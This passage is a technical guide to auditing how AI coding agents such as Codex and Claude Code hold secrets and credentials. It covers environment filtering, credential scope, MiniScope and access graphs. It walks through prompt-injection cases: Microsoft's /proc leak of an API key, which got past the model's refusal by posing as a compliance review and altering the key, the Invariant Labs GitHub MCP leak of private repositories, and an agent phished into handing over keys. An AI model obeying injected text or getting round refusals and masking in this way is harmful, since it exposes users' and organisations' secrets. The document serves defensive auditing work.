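*Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI feeds such logs to an AI agent that investigates security alerts. This is a sensible use, but it gives another agent, with its own permissions and storage, access to whatever the first one printed. The audit should therefore cover the log server and its readers.

By default, Codex also takes snapshots of the shell's environment to speed up repeated commands. Vaughan (2026) warns in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* that these snapshots put API keys on disk in plain text. A key can therefore end up in a file even if the developer never wrote it to one.

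A tool's filters can differ in which secrets they mask. Documentation for an AI tool for TYPO3, a content management system, describes how the tool used one filter for text sent to the model's provider and another for text saved in its database. When the developers tested twelve forms of secret, the first filter masked eleven and the second masked four, so the tool could remove a secret from a prompt and then save the same secret in the database.

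### How Codex filters what a command receives

A wrapper can start a process with a smaller set of variables than its own. In Codex, the setting `shell_environment_policy` determines what commands receive. It works in this order:

1. `inherit` chooses the starting set. `all` copies everything, `core` copies a few basics such as the user's name and home folder, and `none` starts with nothing.
2. The default filter, if it is on, removes every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, in capitals or not.
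3. `exclude` removes further variables by name or pattern. `AWS_*`, for example, covers every name that starts with those letters.
4. `set` adds variables with values written in the configuration, or replaces existing ones.
5. `include_only`, if the operator uses it, removes everything that isn't on its list.

The order of the last two steps is easy to get wrong. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* described values from `set` as always taking precedence. A newer edition with Chinese headings, OpenAI's *示例配置*, explains that the list of permitted names can still remove them. *Advanced Configuration* prints an example that sets `MY_FLAG` and then permits only `PATH` and `HOME`. Under the order in the newer edition, no command would receive `MY_FLAG`. This mistake is fairly harmless, because the operator loses a setting and doesn't leak a secret. The newer edition also combines `exclude`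 and `include_only` in a table called `filters` and calls the separate lists legacy settings.

The defaults have become more permissive. Codex originally passed on only the core set of variables, to avoid leaking credentials. OpenAI then changed the default for `inherit` to `all`, explaining that `core` had been "too clever" and that users could control the environment when starting Codex. The default name filter stayed on after that change. The documentation still listed it as on in June 2026, but listed it as off by September. A current installation with no custom settings should therefore pass every variable to every command.

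A reviewer can easily misread the filter's switch, `ignore_default_excludes`, because setting it to `true` turns the filter off. OpenAI's sample sets it to `false`, so a team that copies the line gets the filter. A team that omits the line doesn't. Vaughan's guide from July 2026 describes the filter as automatic, and many readers probably still rely on advice like that. The documentation doesn't show which version of the program changed this behavior, so an auditor should test the installed version.

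OpenAI's point that users can choose the environment at launch has some merit. If a developer starts Codex without the cloud key, neither the wrapper nor its commands have it, which is better than filtering. But users can't leave out a secret that the wrapper itself needs, such as the model provider's key. This approach also depends on users knowing which secrets are in their terminal's environment, and a shell profile may have accumulated them for years.

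Two other features can get around the filter. One is that Codex lets commands run in a login shell, which reads the user's profile when it starts. If the secret comes from a file that this shell reads, the shell sets it again after Codex has removed it. Login shells are on by default, and OpenAI describes turning them off as optional hardening.

The second feature is remote execution, where the wrapper runs on one machine and its commands run on another. Codex used to build the environment on the wrapper's machine and send it across, so remote commands could inherit values from the wrong machine. OpenAI's *codex-exec-server* (2026) describes a change that makes the remote machine start with its own variables and apply the policy to those. An auditor therefore also has to check the remote machine for secrets.

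### A name filter on the issue-sorting agent

If the issue-sorting agent used a filter like Codex's, the filter would remove `MODEL_API_KEY`, `GITHUB_TOKEN` and `CLOUD_DEPLOY_KEY` from the environment of every child process. `DATABASE_URL` and `CHAT_WEBHOOK` are also secrets, but they would remain because their names don't match the filter's patterns.

Real filters have the same flaw. *Module secret_keys*, the documentation for a Rust library that sorts variables into secret and harmless ones, lists `DATABASE_URL` as a harmless example. It also acknowledges that the library lets through private URLs for posting to Slack. TYPO3's tool for reading environment variables missed a GitHub token because the variable was called `GITHUB_PAT`. A person might guess that "PAT" stands for "personal access token", but a search for "token" won't match it.

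The filter also breaks tools that need the credentials it removes. Suppose the comment tool runs GitHub's command-line program as a child process. That program needs `GITHUB_TOKEN` to log in, so commenting fails once the token is gone. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the symptom as an unexplained authentication error, with no hint that Codex removed the credential. A developer may spend an hour on the error and then look for the quickest way to restore the token.

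In Codex, the developer can't restore the token through `include_only`, which only removes variables. Turning off the default filter brings back all three secrets it removed. The developer could instead write the token's value under `set`, but this puts another copy in a configuration file and gives it to every command, including those from the shell tool. A shell command then has three of the five secrets, one of which can be used to change the project's code.

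| Secret | In the wrapper | In a shell command with the name filter | After the developer restores the token | With an allowlist for the shell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `MODEL_API_KEY` | Yes | No | No | No |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| `CLOUD_DEPLOY_KEY` | Yes | No | No | No |
| `DATABASE_URL` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| `CHAT_WEBHOOK` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Longer lists of forbidden names help somewhat. Vaughan recommends one with 13 entries, including `DATABASE_URL` and any name containing PASSWORD. It would catch the agent's database address but not `CHAT_WEBHOOK`. Vaughan combines the list with `inherit = "core"`, which would have removed both variables on its own.

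### Allowlists

An allowlist names the variables a process may receive and drops everything else. If someone later adds a secret to the wrapper, an allowlist will drop it by default, whereas a name filter will pass it on unless the secret's name looks suspicious. An allowlist can also fail, usually by dropping a variable that a program needs, but people notice that quickly.

Bernstein, a program that launches coding agents, passes every agent the same short list of environment variables and adds a few for each one. Claude Code also gets `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, Codex gets the OpenAI key and two OpenAI settings, and a generic agent gets no keys. The shared list leaves out proxy addresses, so users on some company networks have to add them by hand. Developers like to let agents inherit the whole environment because it avoids this kind of inconvenience.

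Bernstein's allowlists could be tighter. The coding agent Aider gets keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, though a given user may need only one. The allowlists also filter only what Bernstein passes to the agent. Claude Code needs its key to reach the model, and unless it does its own filtering, it will pass the key to every command it runs.

The issue-sorting agent's wrapper should use a separate allowlist for each tool, rather than one for all child processes, because the comment tool needs the GitHub token and the shell doesn't. Codex's configuration lets an operator name the variables to forward to each MCP server, so a developer could move the comment tool to a local server and keep all secrets out of the shell's list.

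### Claude Code's scrubbing

Claude Code's `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` setting removes secrets from the environment of child processes. Microsoft reports that it turns on automatically in GitHub Actions workflows that people without write access to the repository can trigger. In these workflows, Claude Code can also run shell commands in Bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox.

A workflow that only maintainers can start may still pass a stranger's text to the model, for example when a maintainer asks Claude Code to review a stranger's proposed change. By Microsoft's description, nothing would turn the scrubbing on automatically in that case, so an operator should set the variable explicitly wherever the agent reads outside text.

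The file *subprocess_env.rs* belongs to an unofficial Rust port of Claude Code's behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence of how Anthropic's program works. In the port, the wrapper keeps its own secrets but removes a list of named variables from the environments of shell commands, hooks, local MCP servers and some other child processes. It deliberately leaves `GITHUB_TOKEN` in place because helper scripts need it to contact GitHub. According to a comment in the code, this token is limited to the job and expires when the workflow ends.

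This is a reasonable compromise for a short-lived token, though the job may last long enough for an attacker to use it. In the issue-sorting agent, someone could have stored a longer-lived token under the same name, and the filter would leave that in place too. A list of known names also can't cover names a company made up, such as `CLOUD_DEPLOY_KEY`. An auditor should test the setting with the job's own variables before relying on it.

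### The wrapper keeps its own copy

Filtering changes only the environment a child process receives, not the parent's. The wrapper usually has to keep the model provider's key because it sends the key with every request. Any tool that runs inside the wrapper's process can therefore still access the key, however thoroughly the wrapper filters the shell's environment.

Microsoft found this gap in Anthropic's GitHub Action for Claude Code and described it in June 2026. To activate the scrubbing, the researchers set up a workflow that people without write access could trigger. Shell commands ran with a cleaned environment. But the file-reading tool, Read, was a function inside the wrapper rather than a separate process, and it ran outside the sandbox with the wrapper's own permissions.

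Linux provides information about running processes as files in a folder called `/proc`, and one of these files contains the environment of whichever process opens it. Read ran in the wrapper's process, so opening the file with Read returned the wrapper's environment. The researchers hid an instruction in the kind of text that arrives in issues and comments, and the model used Read to open the file. The result contained Anthropic's API key, which an attacker could then have sent out through any channel the workflow allowed, such as an issue comment.

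Two other defences failed. The model was likely to refuse to reveal something that looked like a key, so the researchers presented the task as a compliance review and had the model alter the key before printing it. The alteration also got the key past GitHub's masking, which hides only text that matches known key formats. Both defences depend on recognising a secret in the output, and neither limits who can read the secret.

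Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128. Read now refuses to open some files in `/proc`. This closes the route that Microsoft found but leaves the key in the process where Read runs, so another tool in that process might reach it another way. Microsoft notes that if Read had run in the same sandboxed process as the shell, the key wouldn't have been in its environment. Moving Read there would be a sturdier fix because it wouldn't depend on a complete list of dangerous files.

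Microsoft's method of finding the flaw is also useful to auditors. The researchers first had an AI model probe the running system from outside for an hour, which produced nothing useful. They then gave the model the code of the GitHub Action and its underlying software kit, and found the gap while directing the model's work. The shell's environment was clean, as it had appeared from outside, but the code showed that another tool did not run in that environment.

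In April 2026, before Microsoft's warning, *Comment and Control* by Guan, Liu and Zhong described attacks on three vendors' agents in such workflows. The attacks again worked because text from outsiders reached an agent that had access to secrets. The vendors paid bounties and made fixes, but issued no CVEs, the public identifiers that vulnerability scanners use to recognise flawed versions. A scanner may therefore miss an installation that lacks the fixes, so an auditor has to compare the installed version with the vendor's release notes.

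Microsoft advises against combining three things in one workflow: untrusted input, access to secrets, and tools that change something or communicate with the outside. The issue-sorting agent has all three. If its file reader is a function inside the wrapper, it has the same weakness Read had, and even a perfect allowlist for the shell wouldn't change that.

A separate process isn't always enough either. On Linux, a process can often read the environment of other processes that run under the same user account. A shell command with a clean environment could then read the wrapper's environment, unless a sandbox hides other processes from it. Deleting the variable after the wrapper reads it may not help, because Linux can still show the value from when the program started. Running the tools under a different user or moving the secrets to a credential broker is more reliable.

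### What to check

An auditor should first find out which processes hold each secret. To avoid exposing real secrets, the auditor can set two environment variables with made-up values, one with TOKEN in its name and one with an ordinary name, before starting the agent in the usual way from its usual folder. The auditor then checks which of the two variables reach each kind of child process, including hooks and local MCP servers, and searches the logs, transcripts and snapshots for the made-up values to see whether the wrapper also saves its environment. Secrets in files, and access through sockets or a metadata service, need a separate check under the account that runs each tool.

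The auditor then lists the tools that run inside each process that holds a secret, following each tool call in the code to see whether it starts a new process or calls a function in the wrapper. File readers, search tools and plugins need particular attention because developers often build them as functions. The auditor should treat any tool that runs in the wrapper's process as having access to every secret in the wrapper, even if the tool's purpose is harmless.

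The auditor also needs to know which users can inspect these processes and the sources of their secrets. These include the account that runs the shell, anyone who can read the container's definition, and anyone with access to the log server. On a self-hosted runner, jobs from different projects may share an account, so one project's agent might be able to read the environment of another project's job.

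The issue-sorting agent's wrapper holds all five secrets. If the file reader runs inside the wrapper and the shell runs under the same user, both tools may be able to reach them. None of the agent's three tools needs the deployment key, the database address or the chat address, so the team can leave these out of the wrapper's environment and won't need to filter them.

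## What each credential permits

Once the team removes the three secrets that no tool needs, the issue-sorting agent's wrapper still holds `MODEL_API_KEY` and `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The auditor has to find out what each one permits, which can't be determined from the variable's name. For example, `GITHUB_TOKEN` may hold a token that expires within hours or one that never expires.

### Five dimensions of scope

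An auditor can describe the scope of any credential by answering five questions:

- Actions: what may the holder do, such as read, write or delete?
- Resources: which repositories, files, accounts or customers do those actions apply to?
- Lifetime: when does the credential stop working?
- Accepting service: which systems will honour it?
- Identity: whose name appears in the logs, and whose rights does the holder borrow?

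The table compares six common kinds of credential. A personal access token is a string that a GitHub user creates to use in place of a password. It comes in an older "classic" form and a newer "fine-grained" one. A cloud role is a named set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an app limited access to an account without revealing the password.

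| Credential | Actions | Resources | Lifetime | Accepted by | Acts as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classic personal access token | Broad groups | All the owner's repositories and those of their organisations | Expiry date optional | GitHub | The person who made it |
| Fine-grained personal access token | A level for each permission | Chosen repositories of one owner | Usually an expiry date, but "never" is possible | GitHub | The person who made it |
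| Automatic GitHub job token | A level for each permission | One repository | Until the job ends | GitHub | An app installed on the repository |
| Cloud role | Those its policy lists | Those its policy lists, sometimes "all" | Often an hour, renewable | Many services of one cloud provider | The role |
| OAuth grant | The scopes the user approved | Often everything of that kind in the account | Short access tokens, often renewable for months | One service or several | The user, through the app |
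| Restricted payment key | Read or write for each kind of record | The whole merchant account | Usually until someone revokes it | The payment provider | The business |

A short lifetime mainly protects against someone who copies a credential and uses it later. It does little against prompt injection, because the agent itself makes the harmful request while the credential is still valid. Limiting the actions and resources a credential covers helps in both cases. Which services accept a credential matters most when several systems trust the same issuer. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes that an OAuth extension called resource indicators lets the issuer restrict a token to a particular service.

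The credential an agent uses affects what an investigator can find out later. If the agent uses a developer's personal token, its comments appear under the developer's name. The automatic job token belongs to an app, so an investigator can at least distinguish the agent's actions from a person's in the logs.

GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends fine-grained tokens over classic ones but lists tasks they don't support, such as contributing to a public project that the user doesn't belong to or working across several organisations at once. A volunteer who wants an agent to contribute to somebody else's project may therefore need a classic token, which can also give the agent access to the private repositories of the volunteer's employer unless the employer blocks such tokens.

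Even a narrow scope usually limits the kind of action but not its details. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticises OAuth scopes for covering an operation but not the values it operates on. Permission to send email, for example, covers any recipient and any text. Similarly, a payment key that permits refunds normally permits them in any amount. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues that common agent frameworks don't make up for this, because they treat access to a tool as authorisation for what the agent does with it.

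### Granted, used and needed

Granted permissions are those the service allows. Used permissions are those the agent has exercised so far. Needed permissions are those the agent's task requires. Any permissions that are granted but not needed are excess, and an attacker can use all of them even though they don't benefit the agent's owner.

Suppose that `GITHUB_TOKEN` in the issue-sorting agent is the automatic token that GitHub creates for each job. The auditor can find its permissions in the job's log, under "Set up job". They come from the `permissions` key in the file that defines the job or, if that key is missing, from a default in the repository or organisation settings. That default used to be read and write access. GitHub (2023) changed it to read-only for new organisations but not for existing ones, so an old project may still give every job a token that can change the project's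 code.

Excess permissions are common, or at least they were. In an older study of the 2,000 most popular public repositories that use GitHub's automated jobs, Palo Alto Networks found that 93% had at least one job definition with more permissions than it needed. About 80% of the projects didn't specify permissions at all. Few of the jobs would have involved an AI agent.

An auditor can use access logs to find which permissions a credential has used. GitHub's Monitor tool passes a job's requests through a local proxy and lists the permissions they required. StepSecurity's *Determine minimum GITHUB_TOKEN permissions using Harden-Runner* describes a commercial product that determines the required permissions from the method and address of each request. For example, a request to download a repository's code requires `contents: read`.

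For the needed permissions, the auditor goes back to the task description. The agent reads issues, looks at code and posts comments, which requires `issues: write` and `contents: read`. (On GitHub, permission to write includes permission to read.) GitHub gives the same two permissions to an example job that opens an issue. If a week of logs showed only normal work, the comparison would look like this:

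| Permission | Granted | Used | Needed | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Write code | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Read issues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Write issues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The developer can remove the excess permissions by listing the two that the job needs in its definition, since GitHub then sets almost all the others to `none`.

GitHub presents Monitor's output as the minimum a job requires, but it lists only the permissions the job used during monitoring. A step that runs only after an error may not have run in that time, and if a developer removes its permission, the step will fail when it is next needed. If an injected instruction made an agent write code during monitoring, the tool would recommend keeping the permission to write code, even if the job doesn't need it. An auditor should therefore investigate any difference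 between used and needed permissions before changing either list.

Even after this repair, the agent has more access than it needs. `issues: write` lets it close any issue in the repository or edit its text, and GitHub has no narrower permission for commenting on one issue. The token also lasts until the job ends, although sorting an issue may take only a minute. According to GitHub, the token can last up to six hours on GitHub's own machines and up to 24 hours on a customer's.

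A different design can reduce the permissions an agent needs. In GitHub's system for running agents in automated jobs, the agent has a read-only token by default. It describes the comment to be posted, and a separate job posts it. The issue-sorting agent wouldn't need write access with this design, so an auditor should question the wrapper's design before accepting the permissions it lists as necessary.

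A task may also have more than one minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's catalogue of 517 APIs, in which a method often lists several scopes, any one of which is enough to call it. If two scopes both permit the required method and each also permits something the other doesn't, neither is narrower, and someone has to decide which extra permission would do less harm.

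### How people store credentials

An excess permission is more dangerous when the credential is easy to copy and works for months. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found long-term keys stored in plain text in many MCP set-ups, often in files that every user of the machine could read. These files included the settings file of Anthropic's Claude Desktop app on a Mac and the conversation logs of the code editors Cursor and Windsurf, which would contain any key a user had typed into the chat.

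A community-made server for the design tool Figma saved the user's token in such a file, and on some machines other users could also change the file. An attacker could replace the token with their own, and the victim would unknowingly save confidential designs in the attacker's account. Trail of Bits gives these cases as examples and doesn't estimate how common they are. *Threat Research* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), a report from the identity company Okta, found the same file permissions in the default settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code.

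Oliveira and Fiser collected the source code of 19,402 MCP servers for *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, a study that the security company Trend Micro published in August 2025. They found recommendations to pass secrets through a `.env` file in 9,294 of the servers, or 48%. This count doesn't show how many users followed the recommendations or how many keys leaked, and a `.env` file that only its owner can read is a much smaller problem than one in a public repository.

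Oliveira and Fiser recommend keeping keys in the operating system's keychain. They wrote a script that fetches the keys when an MCP server starts and passes them to the server as environment variables. The keys are no longer stored in a plain-text file, but any child process of the server can still inherit them.

A keychain also doesn't help if the agent can read from it and be tricked. *Phishing the agent* (Daly, 2026) describes a test in which an agent came to a web form that asked for an email address. It entered the address and also its password, an API key and a GitHub personal access token. The agent ran on an uncensored model, so the test is weak evidence of how often commercial agents would do this. It is still a good reason to limit what each credential can do, however well the team stores it.

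*SkillScope* (2026), a larger survey, traced what agent skills can do and checked for actions beyond the user's task. It confirmed 6,590 over-privileged skills among 68,312, or just under 10%.

### One token for public and private repositories

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a leak that required no stolen credential. Its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The user's account had several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game.

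The researchers, acting as the attacker, posted an issue containing a prompt injection in the public repository. When the user asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues, it followed the injected instructions, read the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one. The pull request made public the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and their salary.

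The token covered too many resources, because it gave access to both the repository where strangers could write and the private repositories they weren't supposed to see. The server's code had no bug. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server worked with the user's account, so it could access the private repositories. Reading files and opening pull requests are ordinary actions for a coding agent, and a token that expired after five minutes would have allowed the same leak. A fine-grained token for the Pacman repository alone would have stopped the agent from reading the private ones.

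Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

For users who need an agent for both kinds of repository, Invariant Labs proposes a rule that allows only one repository per session. A program outside the model blocks any call that names a different repository from earlier calls. The company sells software that enforces such rules, which may explain why it calls ordinary token permissions too rigid. Still, the criticism has merit, because a token can't allow access to either of two repositories while preventing access to both in one session. A careful user can get nearly the same protection by making two fine-grained tokens and starting a separate session with each.

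The issue-sorting agent is safe from this leak if it uses the automatic job token, which covers one repository. If someone stored a classic personal access token under the same name, it has the same weakness as the agent in the demonstration.

### The case for broad tokens

Developers have sensible reasons for using broad tokens. A narrow one takes longer to set up, and if it lacks a permission, the job fails. GitHub warns that switching a repository's default to read-only may break working jobs, and that it is hard to find every permission a complicated job needs. Developers notice these problems at once, but they see the harm a broad token can do only if something goes wrong.

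Another reason is that nobody knows an agent's tasks in advance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan writes that companies typically end up giving an agent a fixed set of credentials for everything its role might ever require.

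This argument is good for a personal assistant that handles email today and travel bookings tomorrow, but poor for the issue-sorting agent, which does the same thing every time. Many agents in automated jobs also repeat one task, so their developers can list the needed permissions in a few minutes.

The usual proposal for agents whose tasks change is to choose permissions when each task arrives. Jha and colleagues want wrappers to derive them from the developer's request, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test doesn't also get write access to the system that builds and releases the software. They also want a separate service to issue the agent a short-lived credential for each operation. GitHub (2026) includes scoped credentials in its security plans for automated jobs.

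### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that finds and enforces the smallest set of permissions for a task. It starts from public documentation that lists which OAuth scopes permit each method, such as reading a message or deleting an event. The agent begins with no permissions. When the user makes a request, the agent submits its planned calls, and a solver outside the model picks the scopes.

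Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the smallest total, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, more than one scope permits 24 of the 37 methods. Suppose a plan has two calls. One scope permits the first call and two other methods, a second scope permits the other call and three further methods, and a third permits both calls and three other methods. Taking the narrowest scope for each call would allow seven methods in total, while the third scope alone would allow five. MiniScope therefore solves

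minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s)

where x(s) is 1 if the solver selects scope s and 0 if it doesn't, on the condition that the selected scopes permit every call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits. This is easy to compute but a crude measure of danger, since one method that deletes files can do more harm than ten that read a calendar. Developers can substitute a different cost.

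MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. The user can approve it for one operation, for the session or permanently. The agent never receives the real credential. It sends each call with a session token, and MiniScope checks the call against the approved scopes before it attaches the credential and forwards the call.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the solver to connectors that ChatGPT and Claude already offered, and found six that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods but needed only 32, and its Notion connector requested scopes covering 32 but needed only 13. The tools in the Gmail and Google Calendar connectors could only read data, yet their permissions also allowed changes and deletions. As with `GITHUB_TOKEN`, the excess is found by subtracting the permissions needed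 from those granted, and these results show that it isn't confined to careless hobby projects.

MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time in tests with invented requests for ten real applications. The burden on users is a more serious objection than this delay. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests required confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. People may stop reading prompts that appear this often. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably legitimate, but a user who nearly always clicks "yes" will be easy to trick into approving a harmful one.

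An example from Zhu and colleagues shows how this could happen. A user asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. MiniScope detects that the new plan requires more access and prompts the user for permission to send and delete messages. A careful user would refuse, but the user expects a prompt because the reply also needs a new permission, and may approve both together.

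MiniScope also can't stop misuse within an approved scope, such as sending the right kind of message to the wrong person. It might not have prevented the GitHub leak either, because it ranks scopes by the methods they permit, and the same method can read both private and public files. Zhu and colleagues suggest limiting the values in each call, for example to one Slack channel, but left this out of the basic design to avoid overwhelming users with prompts.

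*Beyond OAuth* tries to include those values from the start. Its system, PAuth, derives the permitted operations and their targets from the user's request. In its tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack, but it would probably do worse in daily use, where requests are often vague. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that such a system can misread an ambiguous request, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. For example, "tidy up the old issues" doesn't specify whether the agent may delete them.

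## How access extends through connected systems

The issue-sorting agent may still have access to production, the servers and storage that the company's customers depend on, after `CLOUD_DEPLOY_KEY` is deleted from its wrapper. If the agent can change a script that another program runs every night with a cloud login, it can act on production through that login without ever holding it. This is transitive authorisation, in which permission on one system lets its holder obtain or trigger permission on another. A list of credential scopes won't reveal it, because a scope describes only what one service allows, not what other systems do with the result.

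### Four ways to gain access indirectly

A credential may let its holder read or create other credentials. A cloud role with permission to read the company's secret store effectively has the permissions of every secret in it. Permission to create credentials is easier to miss. GitHub's `id-token: write` lets a job request a short-lived token and use it to log in to a cloud provider such as AWS. According to GitHub, it doesn't allow any change to the repository's content, so someone who checks only which jobs can alter code would miss it. An auditor would have to look in the cloud provider's settings to find out what the login permits.

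The agent may also be able to edit files that a more privileged system later executes. Build scripts are the usual example, but Jha and colleagues also describe agents that edit the definitions of automated jobs and the templates companies use to create cloud resources. These are ordinary text files in the agent's folder, so a wrapper that treats shell commands as dangerous and file edits as routine will allow the edits.

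A server may use its own permissions to carry out any caller's requests. If an MCP server logs in to a customer database with an administrator's password and answers anyone who can connect, every agent that connects has an administrator's access to the data, even if the agent's own credentials permit nothing. Such a server can also let one user act as another. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* discusses servers that issue an identifier, for instance for a shopping cart, and accept it in later tool calls. If the server doesn't check who presents the identifier, anyone who obtains or guesses it can act on another user's cart. The server should store each identifier with its owner and take the caller's identity from a verified token.

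Finally, agents can delegate tasks to one another, and Jha and colleagues mention a protocol for this called Agent2Agent. If the issue-sorting agent can send tasks to a release agent, and the release agent's wrapper accepts tasks from any other agent, the sorting agent can release software through it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a release agent that reads the issue tracker for instructions will also read the sorting agent's comments.

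### The access graph

An auditor can find these combinations by drawing a graph whose nodes are identities (users, agents, cloud roles), secrets, and resources such as files, jobs and databases. An arrow, or edge, from A to B means that whoever controls A can read, obtain, change or trigger B. The agent starts with its tools and every credential its processes can obtain, and its effective access is everything it can reach from there by following the edges.

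Each edge needs its verb. Reading a secret is enough to use it, but reading a script doesn't let anyone change what the script does, so a path can continue from a script to the job that runs it only if the agent can change the script. The auditor can record this as a condition on the edge between the script and the job. The search is then short:

```
reached = the nodes where the agent starts
repeat
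    for each edge from A to B:
        if A is in reached and the edge's conditions hold:
            add B to reached, and note which edge led there
until a whole pass adds nothing new
```

The search always ends, because every pass except the last adds at least one node. It needs repeated passes because a condition that fails at first may hold later. For example, using a database password requires both the password and a network route to the database, and the agent may gain the route only after it reaches another machine. The auditor can follow the noted edges backwards from any node to get a path that someone else can check step by step.

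The auditor can look up some conditions, such as a permission in a settings file, but others depend on a person's decision. The auditor should keep edges that require human approval and record who approves each one and what that person sees when deciding. The auditor can then run the search twice, first as if people refused every request and then as if they granted every request. Anything that appears only in the second result is protected by nothing but the approvers' attention. An approval shouldn't count as a condition if the agent can reach a credential that can grant it.

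The main weakness of the method is that an edge the auditor forgot looks the same as two systems with no connection between them. To find missing edges, the auditor can check which programs read or run each thing the agent can change, and under which login. This usually means talking to other teams, since the people who built the agent may not know about a nightly job, for example.

### From an issue to production storage

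Suppose the team has deleted `CLOUD_DEPLOY_KEY`, but `GITHUB_TOKEN`, the token GitHub automatically creates for each job, still grants write access to the repository's code. A nightly job runs a build script from that repository and logs in to the cloud under a role that can write to production storage.

| From | Edge | To | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text of a public issue | can influence | The agent | The wrapper gives the text to the model |
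| The agent | can use | `GITHUB_TOKEN` | A tool has access to the token |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | can change | The build script | The token has `contents: write`, and the main branch accepts changes without review |
| The build script | can control | The nightly job | The agent can change the script |
| The nightly job | can obtain | The cloud role | The job has `id-token: write`, and the cloud provider accepts its token |
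| The cloud role | can change | Production storage | The role's policy permits writing |

If all the conditions hold, a stranger who posts an issue can reach production storage. The nightly job requests a new cloud token each time it runs, so it doesn't need a stored key. The token's short lifetime doesn't block this path, because the attacker's code would run inside the job while the job is logged in.

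Whether the path works in practice depends on GitHub's rules, which do block some versions of it. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, most events caused by the job token don't start new jobs. If the agent pushes a changed script, a job that normally runs after every push stays idle. The purpose is to prevent jobs from accidentally starting one another in a loop. Any protection against attackers is a side effect, and it covers only some of the ways a job can start:

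| What starts the privileged job | After a change made with the job token | After the same change made with a personal access token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New code arriving in the repository | The job doesn't start | The job starts |
| A new pull request | The job waits until someone with write access approves it | The job starts |
| A schedule | The job starts at its next set time | The same |
| A direct request to run the job | The job starts if the token permits the request | The same |
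| The end of another job | The job starts when the other one finishes | The same |

The nightly job starts on a schedule, so the rule about events doesn't help. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* confirms that scheduled jobs run on the latest version of the default branch, the repository's main line of development. If the agent's change is on that branch by evening, the job will run it that night, so GitHub's rules allow this path. A more frequent schedule would leave even less time for anyone to notice the change, and GitHub allows a job to run every five minutes.

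The last two rows of the table are worth checking even if a project has no nightly job. A direct request can name a branch other than the default, so a review rule for the main branch may not prevent a job from running a changed script from another branch. A job that starts when another ends can have secrets and write access that the earlier job lacked. GitHub allows this so that developers can keep the first job unprivileged, but it warns against running untrusted code in the second. If such a job follows the issue-sorting job and uses a file that the agent can influence, the agent may reach the second job's secrets within minutes.

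An attacker might prefer to edit the nightly job's definition. In *Workflows vs actions*, a 2021 forum thread, a user found that GitHub blocked the job token from changing these definitions and that no permission in the job's settings allowed it. The thread is old, so an auditor who relies on this rule should test it in an empty repository. The worked path doesn't depend on the rule, because the build script is an ordinary file.

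Setting `contents: read` under `permissions` in the definition of the issue-sorting job cuts the path by removing the edge from `GITHUB_TOKEN` to the build script. GitHub lets developers set permissions for a single job, so another job in the same file can keep write access if it needs it. The same change follows from comparing granted and needed permissions, but a developer who saw only "write code: excess" in that comparison might have postponed it, whereas the full path makes its urgency clear.

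The team could instead require a review of every change to the main branch, but this protects production only if the reviewer notices a bad line in a build script. The team could also narrow the cloud role so that the nightly job can write only test results. This takes more work but protects production from everyone who can change the script, including a developer whose laptop has been infected, whereas `contents: read` protects it only from this agent. None of these repairs undoes earlier changes, so the auditor should also check the script's history for changes the agent made while it had write access.

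After any repair, the auditor should run the search again. For example, the issue-sorting agent still has `issues: write`, and another team may have a job that runs when someone adds a label to an issue. GitHub doesn't start that job when the agent adds the label with the job token, but it does if somebody has stored a personal access token in `GITHUB_TOKEN` instead.

### How the user's identity gets lost

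After an attack through the nightly job, the cloud provider's log would probably show the cloud role. GitHub associates scheduled runs with a person, but this may be whoever last changed which branch is the default. If a program pushes code with a deploy key (a login key that belongs to a repository) and the push starts a job, GitHub shows the administrator who verified the key as the person who pushed. An investigator who relies on these fields may question the wrong employee. To find the issue-sorting agent, the investigator has to trace the change in storage to the nightly job, then to the altered script, and then to the job that altered it.

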